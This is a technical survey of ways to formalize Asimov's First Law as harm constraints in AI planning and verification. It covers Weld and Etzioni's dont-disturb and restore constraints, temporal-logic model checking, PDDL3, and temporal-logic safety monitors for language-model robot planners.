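# Formalizing Asimov's First Law as a harm constraint in AI planning and verification

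## What Asimov's First Law asks, and the two methods used to compute it

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his science fiction, and they first appeared together in his 1942 short story "Runaround". The First Law is "A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ...". Its first half, the injury clause, forbids causing harm, and its second half, the inaction clause, forbids letting harm happen. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

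The two clauses are separate requirements, and Asimov separated them in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Some robots in the story carry only the injury clause, because ordinary robots keep destroying themselves trying to rescue people who are in no real danger from radiation. The shortened law would allow a robot to let go of a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

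AI researchers have since treated the law as an engineering problem. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) posed four questions that any attempt must address. How can a designer define "harm" formally when the everyday notion is so rich and vague? How can an agent avoid harmful actions without needing an impractical amount of computation? What should it do when its goals conflict with avoiding harm? When should it stop a person from harming herself? They answered the first three in part, for a simplified kind of world, and only sketched an answer to the fourth.

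Two scenarios motivated Weld and Etzioni. In one, a construction robot ordered to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a softbot (a software robot that acts inside a computer) ordered to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files that have no tape backup. Both machines follow their orders, and the trouble comes entirely from what the orders left out. Weld and Etzioni concluded that some ways of carrying out an order are worse than others and that an agent should sometimes refuse. The softbot case also stretches Asimov's word "harm" a good deal, since the damage is lost work and nobody is hurt.

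Someone has to make the First Law specific before a program can apply it. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000, calls the law too general to implement directly and replaces it with statements that one can test on a system, such as "Never delete a user's file." Two methods can apply such statements. Classical planning can build them into the search for a plan as restrictions, while model checking checks everything an existing plan or program could do against them.

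### Classical planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a desired one. A planner is a program that does this, given a description of the starting state, a goal and a list of the available actions.

For the softbot, a state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment: paper.tex is on the disk, it has no copy on tape, and disk use is above 90%. The goal is a condition that must hold when the plan ends, here that disk use is below 90%. An action has a precondition, which must be true before the action can run, and an effect, the set of facts it changes. The precondition for deleting paper.tex is that the file exists. The effects are that the file no longer exists and, if the file is large enough, that disk use falls below 90%. Writing paper.tex to tape has the same precondition, and its effect is a copy on tape.

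Some effects are conditional, with the form "when S holds, E follows". For example, a command that empties a folder removes paper.tex only if the file is in that folder. A planner can therefore protect the file by moving it out before running the command.

Weld and Etzioni had in mind a partial-order planner, which works backwards from the goal. It picks an action that achieves an unmet condition, then adds that action's preconditions to the list of conditions still to be met. It leaves two actions unordered until there is a reason to order them. It also records which action supplies each condition to which later action, and checks for threats, which are actions that could come between the two and destroy the condition.

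Suppose the user wants disk use below 90% and a copy of paper.tex on tape. The planner chooses to delete paper.tex for the first goal and to write it to tape for the second, with no order between the two actions. But the file must exist to be written to tape, and deleting it first would make that impossible. The planner resolves this threat by putting the deletion last.

Without the second request, the planner can return a plan with a single action, which deletes paper.tex. This plan is valid in classical planning because the precondition is true at the start and the goal is true at the end. The loss of the paper is a side effect, a change that isn't part of the goal, and nothing in the problem statement marks it as bad. Weld and Etzioni adapted threat detection, which protects one part of a plan from another, to protect conditions the user cares about. Their stricter constraint, dont-disturb,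 forbids any action in a plan from making a stated condition false if it was true at the start.

All of this depends on the strong assumptions that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that each action is indivisible and has effects the agent can predict with certainty, and that nothing except the agent changes the world. A softbot alone on a machine at night comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a robot beside a busy highway is far from meeting them, because cars move whether or not the robot does anything. Weld and Etzioni listed relaxing the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important question they left open.

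The last assumption, that the agent is the only source of change, matters especially for the First Law. Under this assumption, nothing changes while the agent does nothing, so nobody who was safe at the start can come to harm through its inaction. Basic classical planning can therefore express much of the injury clause but almost nothing of the inaction clause.

### Model checking

Weld and Etzioni also considered a more general method, in which a designer writes the constraint in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time, and the agent must prove that each action is harmless before taking it. They found this elegant but computationally intractable. Gordon later responded to their call to arms with a method that also uses temporal logic but restricts the problem to a finite model.

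The model, S, consists of a finite number of states and the permitted steps between them. A run is a path through these states, and it may go on forever. A property, P, is a precise statement that is true or false of each run. S ⊨ P, read "S satisfies P", means that P is true of every run the model allows. A model checker checks whether this holds by searching every state the system can reach, and the search ends because there are finitely many. If S does not satisfy P, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a particular run that breaks the property.

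Linear temporal logic, the usual language for these properties, treats time as a single line and adds two operators to ordinary logic. □p means "always p": p is true at every moment from now on. ◇p means "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment. (Many recent papers write G and F instead.) Two combinations of them turn up constantly:

- An Invariance property has the form □¬p, "p never happens".
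- A Response property has the form □(p → ◇q), "whenever p happens, q eventually follows".

In the disk example, a housekeeping program runs all the time. When disk use passes 90%, it writes paper.tex to tape and deletes the file in its next step. Between any two steps of the program, the paper's author may edit the file once. Let "lost" mean that the latest version of the paper exists nowhere. The model checker finds that the Invariance property □¬lost fails, and gives a counterexample in which the program writes the file to tape, the author edits it, and the program deletes it. The check shows that writing to tape and then deleting is a sound plan only when the agent is the only source of change.

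A programmer might repair this by having the program compare the file with the tape copy and, in the same indivisible step, delete the file if they match. If they don't match, the program writes the tape again. Now □¬lost holds, but the Response property □(full → ◇¬full), where "full" means that disk use is above 90%, fails. In the counterexample, the author edits the file after every tape write, so the comparison always fails and the program keeps rewriting the tape forever. The first version of the program always freed the disk but sometimes lost the paper.

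The method is valuable because its search is exhaustive. In one case that Gordon cites, a model checker examined a system for making buildings more resistant to earthquakes and found an error that would have made the vibrations worse. But an exhaustive search can take a lot of computation, and the amount needed to check a joint plan for several agents grows exponentially with the number of agents. Techniques for reducing the search help in some cases, and Gordon mentions a system with 10<sup>120</sup> states among the largest anyone had checked by then. A "yes" applies only to the model. If the programmer had left the author's edits out of the model, the checker would have passed the first version of the program.

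### The two clauses as two kinds of property

The halves of the First Law fit these two forms quite naturally. Let "injure" mean that an action of the robot injures a person. The injury clause then becomes an Invariance property:

□¬injure

Let "danger" mean that a person is heading for harm that the robot could prevent, and let "protect" mean that the robot prevents it. The inaction clause becomes a Response property:

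□(danger → ◇protect)

This pairing is an interpretation that neither Gordon nor Weld and Etzioni propose. It mainly shows why the second clause is much harder than the first. A robot that is switched off always satisfies □¬injure, but it fails the Response property as soon as it leaves one person in danger without help. The first formula concerns only the robot's actions and their results, while the second needs a model of what people are doing and what will happen to them if the robot does nothing. The assumptions of classical planning exclude such a model.

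A robot breaks an Invariance property at a definite moment, and a record of its behaviour up to that moment is enough to prove the violation. A Response property may have no such moment, because the response could still come later. Only a run that continues forever without the response, like the loop above, violates it.

This pairing has a weakness because "eventually" sets no deadline. If "protect" meant only that the robot comes to a person's aid, a robot that arrived an hour after the accident would satisfy the formula. One remedy is to require the response before the harm occurs. Another is to replace "eventually" with a conditional "never", requiring that if a person is in danger and the robot has a safe path to her, she never comes to harm. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) proved a property of roughly this second form for a simulated robot,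 stated in terms of the robot's beliefs. The Response form is therefore a natural first translation of the inaction clause, but a designer would probably end up verifying a different one.

### The work from 1994 to the present

The main steps before 2026 run as follows.

- 1994: Weld and Etzioni put constraints against harm into a classical planner.
- 2000: Gordon applies model checking to agents that change their own plans by learning.
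- 2015: Dennis and colleagues model-check a consequence engine, a robot component that simulates each available action, scores the predicted outcomes for people and robot, and filters the actions.
- 2024: *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics for a "governor" agent, which under the First Law prefers whichever task keeps the human further from danger. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) turns the law from a prohibition into a preference, by giving low harm to others a higher probability than high harm in the distribution of outcomes that an agent prefers.
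- 2025: *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses a benchmark named ASIMOV to measure how closely AI models agree with people about whether an instruction is desirable in a given situation, with and without a written set of rules.

In several recent systems, a language model rather than a specialist writes the formal constraint. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes two of them. Safety Chip translates constraints from ordinary language into linear temporal logic and removes any proposed action that would violate them. In RoboGuard, a trusted language model turns safety rules into temporal-logic specifications, and the system then builds a controller that reconciles them with a plan that may be malicious. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) turns legal rules into constraints on a robot's motion planner, so that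 illegal actions are ruled out before the robot can take them.

Translation into a formal language is the weak step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents that run on language models. It reports that over 96% of translations into PDDL, the standard input language for classical planners, were grammatical, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. On a different benchmark, translation into linear temporal logic was 44.4% accurate, and 86.11% accurate when the translation tool could resolve ambiguities interactively. The two sets of figures are not comparable, and the first concerns planning problems in general rather than rules about harm. Still, a planner or model checker that receives the wrong formula will enforce it, and its proofs will not show the error.

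## Forbidding harm inside a planner: the dont-disturb constraint

A designer can keep a classical planner from returning harmful plans by ranking the possible outcomes and having the planner look for the best, or by forbidding some plans outright. Weld and Etzioni chose the second approach with dont-disturb, a constraint that a planner can enforce with little more than the threat detection it already has.

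### Why not a utility function?

A utility function ranks states of the world from better to worse, so that a machine with a full disk ranks above one that has lost somebody's paper. Many researchers were working on utility functions in 1994, and such functions describe harm much more richly than a list of forbidden changes. Weld and Etzioni objected to the amount of computation this requires. Planning with a utility function is an optimization problem, so the planner can't stop at the first plan that works, and in the worst case it must examine every plan to find the best one. A planner with constraints can stop as soon as it finds a plan that reaches the goal without violating any of them.

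Weld and Etzioni also rejected general temporal logic because it required too much computation. They rejected ILP and ZENO, two planners of the time that accepted goals with times attached, for the same reason.

They also considered reactive agents, which respond directly to their surroundings without planning ahead. A designer could try to engineer the responses so that none of them does harm, but she would have to repeat the work for every goal the agent might pursue and for every user with a different idea of harm. With constraints, such a user can just add or remove a sentence.

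In the narrower language, a plan either breaks a constraint or doesn't, so a user can't express that losing a thesis is worse than losing a shopping list, and the planner can't accept a small harm to avoid a large one. Weld and Etzioni left open whether an agent could handle such tradeoffs without computationally demanding decision theory. A user also can't require that one event come before another.

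The planner can also miss indirect harm. To limit computation, the formalism bans general rules about how facts depend on each other, so the description of an action must list every fact it changes. For example, the description of moving block A from block B to block C must include the fact that B is now clear, although a planner with the right rule could infer this. The planner can therefore avoid only the effects that somebody wrote down. Suppose paper.tex won't print without refs.bib, but the description of deleting refs.bib doesn't mention this. Then no constraint about keeping papers printable will stop the planner from deleting refs.bib.

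### The definition

A dont-disturb constraint takes a single logical sentence, C. The main example in Weld and Etzioni protects files that have no backup. In slightly shortened notation it is:

dont-disturb(on-tape(f) ∨ file(f))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. The sentence is true of paper.tex as long as the paper is on tape, on the disk or both, and false otherwise.

Let W<sub>0</sub> be the description of the world at the start and W<sub>j</sub> the description after the plan's j-th action. A substitution θ puts particular things in place of the variables, for example paper.tex in place of f, and Cθ is the sentence that results. A plan with n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every substitution θ:

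if W<sub>0</sub> ⊨ Cθ, then W<sub>j</sub> ⊨ Cθ

Under dont-disturb, every instance of C that was true at the start must still be true after each action. The agent can't expose a private file in one step and hide it again in the next. The restore constraint, covered in the next section, is weaker and applies only at the end of the plan. If the planner leaves some actions unordered, every order the plan allows must satisfy the dont-disturb constraint.

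The planner's baseline for judging harm is therefore the state of the world when the agent receives its command. Weld and Etzioni illustrate this with a constraint that keeps Gore's files private. The agent must not make any of them readable, but if his .plan file is already readable, the agent has no duty to protect it, because the constraint forbids only new violations.

They chose this baseline so that the user's constraints could never contradict each other. An ordinary constraint requires C to be true over some period, and a user can easily ask for two things that can't both be true. No general procedure can decide whether a given set of ordinary constraints has this fault. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. This is a weak kind of consistency, since the constraints can still leave the agent unable to do anything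 useful.

One of their examples doesn't fit the definition. They claim that dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", is legal and forbids the agent to change whether P is true of anything. It is legal, but it forbids nothing, because nothing can have P and lack P at once. The sentence is therefore false of everything at the start, so the "if" part of the definition never applies and every plan passes, even one that changes P everywhere. The effect they describe takes two constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) to keep P true wherever it starts true and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) to keep it false wherever it starts false. The mistake may not matter in practice, since a program that splits a sentence at each "and" and checks the parts separately would treat the one constraint as two.

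### How the planner enforces it

Before the planner adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint, using a function called violation. The function takes an effect E and a constraint C and returns the condition under which E would break C. There are three kinds of answer:

- False, if the effect can't break the constraint.
- True, if the effect is bound to break it.
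- A logical expression, if the effect breaks the constraint only in some circumstances.

An action that makes P false violates the constraint dont-disturb(P ∨ Q) only if Q is also false, so violation(¬P, P ∨ Q) returns ¬Q.

If the function returns anything other than false, the planner has to make one of four repairs before going on.

**Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the starting state, the planner adds the action without further precautions.

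**Confront.** If the effect is conditional on some S, the planner adds the action and a new subgoal that S be false when the action runs. For example, the planner might move paper.tex out of a folder before emptying the folder.

**Evade.** The planner adds the action but makes sure that the condition returned by `violation` will be false after the action runs. It does this with goal regression, which works out what must be true before an action for something to be true after it.

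**Refuse.** Otherwise the planner rejects the action and goes back to look for another way to reach the subgoal.

Confront and evade both add a subgoal that defuses the threat, but confront prevents the harmful effect, while evade lets it happen and keeps the constraint satisfied another way. Evade is therefore possible only when the constraint contains an "or". The timing also differs, because evade's alternative must hold after the action. For example, if a single command deletes a file and blanks the tape, a tape copy made beforehand doesn't help, because the command erases it too. Regressing the constraint through the command shows this.

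The user asks the softbot to get disk use below 90% under the constraint dont-disturb(on-tape(f) ∨ file(f)). The planner considers the Unix command "rm paper.tex", which deletes the paper. One effect of the command is ¬file(paper.tex). For this effect, violation returns ¬on-tape(paper.tex), meaning that the deletion breaks the constraint if the paper isn't on tape.

The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists at the start. It can't confront it either, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. That leaves evading or refusing. To evade, the planner needs paper.tex to be on tape after the deletion. Since rm doesn't touch the tape, regression gives the subgoal that the file be on tape before the deletion. The finished plan therefore writes paper.tex to tape and then deletes it. The planner adds this backup even though no one told it to and the constraint doesn't mention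 backups.

Taken literally, the first repair allows plans that the definition forbids. Suppose the user also wants the tape blank at the end. Erasing it has the effect that paper.tex isn't on tape. That was already true at the start, so the planner disavows the effect and adds the action. The resulting plan writes the paper to tape, deletes the file and then erases the tape, so the paper is lost. This plan violates the definition because "on tape or still a file" was true of paper.tex at the start and is false at the end. A planner could avoid this by disavowing an effect only when the sentence in the constraint was false at the start.

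### What the checks cost

Each call to violation takes time O(ec), meaning that the time grows at most in proportion to e times c. Here e is the number of facts in the action's effects, and c is the number of basic terms in the constraint after the planner has rewritten it as "or" clauses joined by "and". Deleting paper.tex has two effects, on the file and on disk use, and the tape constraint has two terms, so the check needs about four comparisons. Checking an action with ten effects against fifty constraints of four terms each needs about 2,000. The check doesn't have to look through the possible states of the world, which number over a billion with only thirty independent yes-or-no facts.

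The repairs also take little computation. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting description, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition S. Evading takes as long as the regression.

It is much harder to know how many plans the planner will go through before it finds a safe one, and Weld and Etzioni offered no bound. Refusals reduce the options at each step. A planner with four options at each of five steps has 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible sequences, and if refusals leave three options, it has 243. But the shortest safe plan may be longer than the shortest plan. With three options at each of seven steps, there are 2,187 sequences, about twice the original number. Confronting and evading add subgoals, which also lengthen the plan. In some cases the planner may never halt.

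When a plan includes deleting a file but doesn't yet specify which one, the violation function may overestimate the threat. The planner still produces only safe plans, but it may miss a safe plan that exists. Weld and Etzioni believed that fixing this would take exponential time in the worst case.

### Three hard cases

If the softbot creates a file, results.txt, halfway through its plan, the constraint lets the softbot delete it at any time. The file was neither on tape nor on disk at the start, so the constraint's sentence was false of it then. This is usually what the user wants, since programs constantly create and discard temporary files. But if the softbot spends six hours computing a valuable results.txt and then needs disk space for a later step, the constraint still allows it to delete the file. Protection begins with the user's next command, when the file is part of the new starting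 state.

The constraint also protects a file by name, regardless of its contents. If the agent copies paper.tex to paper2.tex, it may delete the copy but not the original, even though their contents are identical.

**Damage already present.** The constraint protects only conditions that are true when the agent receives its command. An agent that finds an oil slick on the highway therefore doesn't have to clean it up, which seems reasonable for a constraint meant to capture only the injury clause. But people who are already injured can lose protection. Suppose a designer writes dont-disturb(¬injured(x)), so that the robot never injures an uninjured person. If Sam already has a broken arm, the constraint allows the robot to break his other arm. A separate condition for each kind of injury would help, but someone would have to list them all, a difficulty discussed in a later section.

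Sometimes an agent can reach its goal only by a forbidden act. If the tape drive is broken, for example, and the only way to free disk space is to delete files without a backup, the agent refuses every deletion and is left without a plan. Weld and Etzioni intended this, because a dont-disturb constraint, like the First Law, overrides a direct order. In practice, the agent may not refuse as clearly as Asimov's robots do, because its planner may keep searching instead of reporting that no safe plan exists.

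The softbot also refuses no matter how small the harm is or how large the benefit. Suppose it could back up a thousand important files if it first deleted one worthless file to make room. If the worthless file has no copy, the softbot can't delete it, so the thousand files are not backed up. A utility function would easily settle this case by weighing the lost file against the backups.

### Constraints in PDDL3

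Weld and Etzioni described their constraint as an addition to one kind of planning algorithm. About a decade later, *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended the planning language PDDL with a standard notation for such rules. PDDL3 lets a user restrict the whole series of states a plan passes through. "Always" requires a condition in every state, and "sometime" requires it in at least one. "Sometime-before" puts two conditions in order, and "always-within" requires one condition to follow another within a time limit, which adds the deadline missing from a plain Response property. One of the paper's examples is the rule that a fragile block can never have anything on top of it.

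These constraints can go in the domain file as well as the file for a single problem. Gerevini and Long allowed this partly because some constraints are safety conditions or legal rules, which a robot could physically break but a valid plan must not. PDDL3 also has soft constraints, each with a penalty that the user sets, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. The language can therefore express both forbidden acts and something close to a utility function.

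The hard "always" constraint is the one most similar to dont-disturb, but it treats the starting state differently. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) explains that "always" also covers the starting state, so a problem has no solution if the condition is false there. Under "always, all of Gore's files are private", one .plan file that was readable at the start would prevent the agent from carrying out any command. A designer can reproduce dont-disturb's behaviour by writing an "always" constraint only for the files that are private in the starting state.

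Bonassi and colleagues also built a program, TCORE, that removes the constraints before planning begins. For each action, it uses regression to find the condition under which the action would break an "always" constraint, and adds the negation of that condition to the action's preconditions. For the action "rm paper.tex" and the constraint "on tape or still a file", the new precondition is that the paper must be on tape. This is the evade repair, applied once to every action in advance. Any classical planner that handles conditional effects can then solve the problem.

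TCORE solved 311 of 416 test problems, while the best of the five other systems solved 235. In one domain TCORE solved only 22 of 98 problems, compared with 58 for the same runner-up, because it has to write out every action for every combination of objects. The problems came from a planning competition and had nothing to do with harm, but the results suggest that hard constraints of this kind are practical for ordinary planners.

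### Constraints on robots that plan with language models

Many recent robot planners are language models, which turn a request in English into a list of actions. They need no hand-written model of the world, and they can solve some problems that classical search can't. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two classical planners on 48 problems of increasing size in each of two domains, with a limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5.2 solved all of them, while the better classical planner, OPTIC, solved 45.8% in one domain and 64.6% in the other. But nothing in how a language model writes a plan guarantees that the plan respects a constraint.

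Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, put the constraints in a monitor separate from the planner. A person writes the constraints in English, such as "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". A language model translates each one into linear temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas, which is easier than writing them. The system joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton, whose state tracks the robot's progress toward satisfying or breaking the rules. Each time the planner, also a language model, proposes an action, the monitor computes the automaton's next state. If that state is a violation, the monitor blocks the action, and a language model explains the violation in English so that the planner can try again.

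They tested this with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, each with one to five constraints. In the navigation tests, the constraints concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms, while the manipulation tests also involved objects.

| Agent | Navigation: task done | Navigation: constraints kept | Manipulation: task done | Manipulation: constraints kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the constraints | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
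| Constraints in the prompt, expert wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

On a real Spot robot with up to ten constraints per task, the monitored agent again kept every constraint. The agent that had only the prompt kept them all in 34% of runs, and in none of those with more than five constraints. In three further tests, Yang and colleagues gave the agents orders that contradicted the constraints. The monitored agent stopped, as an agent under dont-disturb would, while the unmonitored agents followed the orders and broke the constraints.

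The 100% figure depends on correct formulas and correct information about the world. In simulation, the monitor read the positions and states of objects directly from the simulator, and the robot trial assumed no mechanical failures. The rules were mostly arbitrary. One required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up a book. The experiment therefore measured whether the robot obeyed the stated rules, and whether those rules prevent harm depends on who writes them.

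Weld and Etzioni's planner finishes a safe plan before the agent acts, whereas the Safety Chip approves one action at a time, a difference that may matter more on a real robot. The Safety Chip checks that the automaton still has a path to a state in which every rule is satisfied, but the robot may not be able to follow that path in practice. For example, it could open the fridge, which is allowed as long as it closes the fridge later, and then find the door jammed.

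Work since then has mostly kept the external check and tried to improve the planner. *LogicGuard* (2025) uses temporal-logic critics to improve language-model planners in simulation. Fan and colleagues first trained small open models on plans that a formal verifier had accepted, then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on the verifier's result. A plan that broke a safety constraint received a lower reward than a safe plan that missed the goal. After training, the larger of their two main models, with 14 billion parameters, solved 88% to 100% of new problems, depending on the domain, and at most 2% of its plans broke a constraint. When a verifier also returned faulty plans for another attempt, success averaged 97.5%, compared with 25% for the untrained model in the same loop. The trained model did somewhat worse when it received the problems in ordinary English, with constraint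 violations rising from 0.5% to 4%.

In the most recent results, from *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 26.5% and 31% of 200 constrained planning prompts. Most of their plans failed because they contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan, which the verifier checks for before it checks safety. Of the 123 plans that could run from start to finish, only one broke a safety constraint. The other 277 were never checked for safety, so the test can't show whether they were safe. No model had room to reason step by step before answering, which probably explains much of the low success rate. Small models that Xu and colleagues trained on such problems reached 70.5% to 76%.

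The training data included a constraint only if it ruled out the plan that an ordinary planner had found and still left another plan possible. A designer of harm constraints might borrow this rule. One small model trained on unconstrained plans reached the goal in 17.5% of tests, and 80% of those plans broke a constraint. The same model trained on problems selected by this rule reached the goal in 59.5% of tests, and 0.8% of those plans broke a constraint.

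Xu and colleagues also ran their planner on a desktop robot arm that stacks blocks. The verifier accepted 19 of 30 plans, and the arm attempted only those. It completed 14 and failed on the other five because it placed a block badly or couldn't reach the top of the stack. The verifier had checked a list of actions such as "put block A on block B", so it couldn't detect that the arm would misplace a block. If the block were heavy, a plan that passed every check could still injure someone standing beside the table.

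Two other systems do some of their checking closer to the moment of action. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduces SafeGate, which draws on two international safety standards for robots and machinery. SafeGate first decides whether to authorize a command, then checks Invariance properties as the robot carries out the plan. *EvoPlan* (2026) applies signal temporal logic to measurements of the robot and its surroundings. This logic is related to linear temporal logic and describes quantities that vary over time. Its constraints can set a minimum distance between the robot and a person, and they apply to the path the robot actually takes.

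## Making the agent undo its side effects: the restore constraint

Some rules are too strict if they apply throughout a plan. To print a compressed file, a softbot must first uncompress it, and dont-disturb(compressed(f)) would forbid that step. The user probably doesn't mind, as long as the softbot recompresses the file before it finishes. Weld and Etzioni therefore added a weaker constraint, restore, which applies only at the end of the plan. Their examples are hanging up phones, closing drawers and putting utensils back. They call an agent tidy if it respects its restore constraints.

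The pothole robot shows why a designer might want the weaker rule. Under dont-disturb(clear(road)), the robot could never drive its steamroller onto a clear road, so it couldn't fill the hole. Under restore(clear(road)), it may block the road while it works but must clear it before it finishes. The rule doesn't prevent harm during the hour the road is blocked, when a car could hit the steamroller. Restore therefore suits conditions whose temporary loss does no harm, which makes it a poor fit for injuries. For example, restore(¬injured(x)) would let a robot break someone's arm as long as the arm healed before the plan ended.

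### The definition and the ranking

A plan with n actions satisfies restore(C) with respect to a goal G if, for every substitution θ:

if W<sub>0</sub> ⊨ Cθ, then W<sub>n</sub> ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Here W<sub>n</sub> is the world after the last action, and G ⊨ ¬Cθ means that the goal logically requires Cθ to be false. If the user orders the softbot to uncompress paper.tex, the softbot can leave the file uncompressed without breaking the constraint. The baseline is again the starting state.

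Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. They reasoned that some conditions are so hazardous that an agent should never cause them, whatever its orders, while tidiness is a general preference that a direct order can override. If the agent can carry out a command only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should go ahead. In Asimov's terms, restore ranks below the Second Law's duty to obey.

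The formula doesn't quite cover that last case. An order to print paper.tex doesn't logically require the file to be uncompressed afterwards. If the machine has no program for compressing files, a plan that prints the paper and leaves the file uncompressed breaks the restore constraint as written. The agent carries out the plan anyway because its planner drops any clean-up goal it can't meet, so part of the ranking comes from the algorithm rather than the definition.

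### Cleaning up in two phases

In the first phase, the planner looks for a safe plan that reaches the goal, ignoring the restore constraints. In the second, it compares the effects of each action in that plan with each restore constraint, using the violation function from the dont-disturb check. If an effect breaks a condition, the planner adds that condition as a clean-up goal, but only if it was true at the start. For an action that affects many things at once, such as uncompressing a whole folder, it adds one clean-up goal for each file that was compressed at the start.

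Suppose paper.tex is compressed, the user wants it printed, and the constraint is restore(compressed(f)). The first phase produces the plan "uncompress, print". In the second phase, the planner finds that uncompressing makes compressed(paper.tex) false, although it was true at the start. It adds compressed(paper.tex) as a goal and chooses the compress action to achieve it. Printing requires an uncompressed file, so the planner puts compress last. The finished plan is "uncompress, print, compress".

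The order of the phases matters because a planner that took up the clean-up goal first would find the file already compressed and add no steps. It would then plan to uncompress it for printing, with nothing in the plan to compress it again.

Clean-up actions can also make a mess. Wiping a counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner checks each new action the same way. It can then add a step to sweep the floor or arrange to catch the crumbs.

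The method can miss a tidy plan that exists. Weld and Etzioni describe a goal that the agent can reach safely by either of two actions, Ax or Ay. Ax makes a mess that no other action can clean up, and Ay makes none. Nothing in the first phase favours Ay, and if it picks Ax, the second phase can't fix the result. For example, suppose the goal is to print a paper stored in a compressed file. Ax uncompresses the file on a machine that has no compress program, while Ay sends the text to the printer without changing the file on disk.

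The planner could reconsider its first-phase choices whenever a clean-up goal fails, but this might make it search every possible way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni kept the simpler method because the problem didn't arise in the cases they studied, and they gave two reasons for this.

Most actions are reversible, at least in software and kitchens. Compressing a file undoes uncompressing it, and a few steps will clean up most kitchen messes. People also make actions easier to reverse by installing dishwashers or writing commands that can be undone. If an action is reversible, choosing it does no lasting damage.

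The second condition, which Weld and Etzioni offered as a conjecture, is that once the planner has reached the main goal, it can usually meet the clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier progress. If both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. If a clean-up goal is impossible, however, the planner may never halt. It is supposed to drop impossible goals, but it can do so only if it discovers that they are impossible.

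### Which actions can an agent undo?

Some later evidence on the first condition comes from *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011), which shows that most standard planning test problems are invertible, meaning that the agent can always get back to its previous state. A problem is invertible if every action has an inverse, makes false only facts that it needed to be true, and makes true only facts that were false.

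These requirements rule out actions that erase the difference between two situations. Suppose a command blanks a tape whether or not the tape holds a copy of paper.tex. The tape ends up blank in both cases, so no fixed sequence of actions can restore the tape's original contents in both.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the state in which the agent takes it. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if all its effects can be undone, and uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes them whatever state the agent acted in. They define this relative to a set of states, which may be every possible state or only those the agent can reach from its starting point. Deleting paper.tex is reversible only in states where the tape holds a copy, so backing up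 the file first makes the deletion reversible.

An action may be reversible, but only at a high cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calculates a recovery budget for actions that can have more than one outcome. A weak budget covers the lowest-cost successful recovery from every outcome, and a strong budget is enough even if the recovery goes as badly as it can.

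Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent, for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1 because the agent can undo it with one action, either removing the item or, if it has become unavailable, searching again. Placing an order is harder to reverse. To get back to a full cart after the item has shipped, the agent must return it, search again and add it again, which costs at least 12. Adding the item may fail any number of times, so the cost has no upper limit. They suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action that has no acceptable strong budget.

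They tested 1,871 actions from standard problems, looking for one recovery policy that worked from every state in which the action was possible. They found a possible recovery for 900 actions and could guarantee a maximum cost for 383 of these. They showed that 158 were irreversible and couldn't classify the other 813. Because 43% of the actions remain unclassified, the results neither confirm nor refute the claim that most actions are reversible. The test was also stricter than the restore constraint requires, since a tidy agent only has to recover from the state it is actually in.

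### Resources that the agent uses up

Some goals require irreversible changes. Weld and Etzioni's example is that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the question is how many eggs to break.

The restore constraint doesn't limit how many eggs the planner breaks to make an omelette. Under restore(whole(egg)), the planner breaks some eggs in the first phase, adds a clean-up goal for each one in the second, and then drops all those goals because no action can mend an egg. It therefore treats a plan that breaks three eggs the same as one that breaks a dozen. A dont-disturb constraint on the eggs would forbid the omelette altogether.

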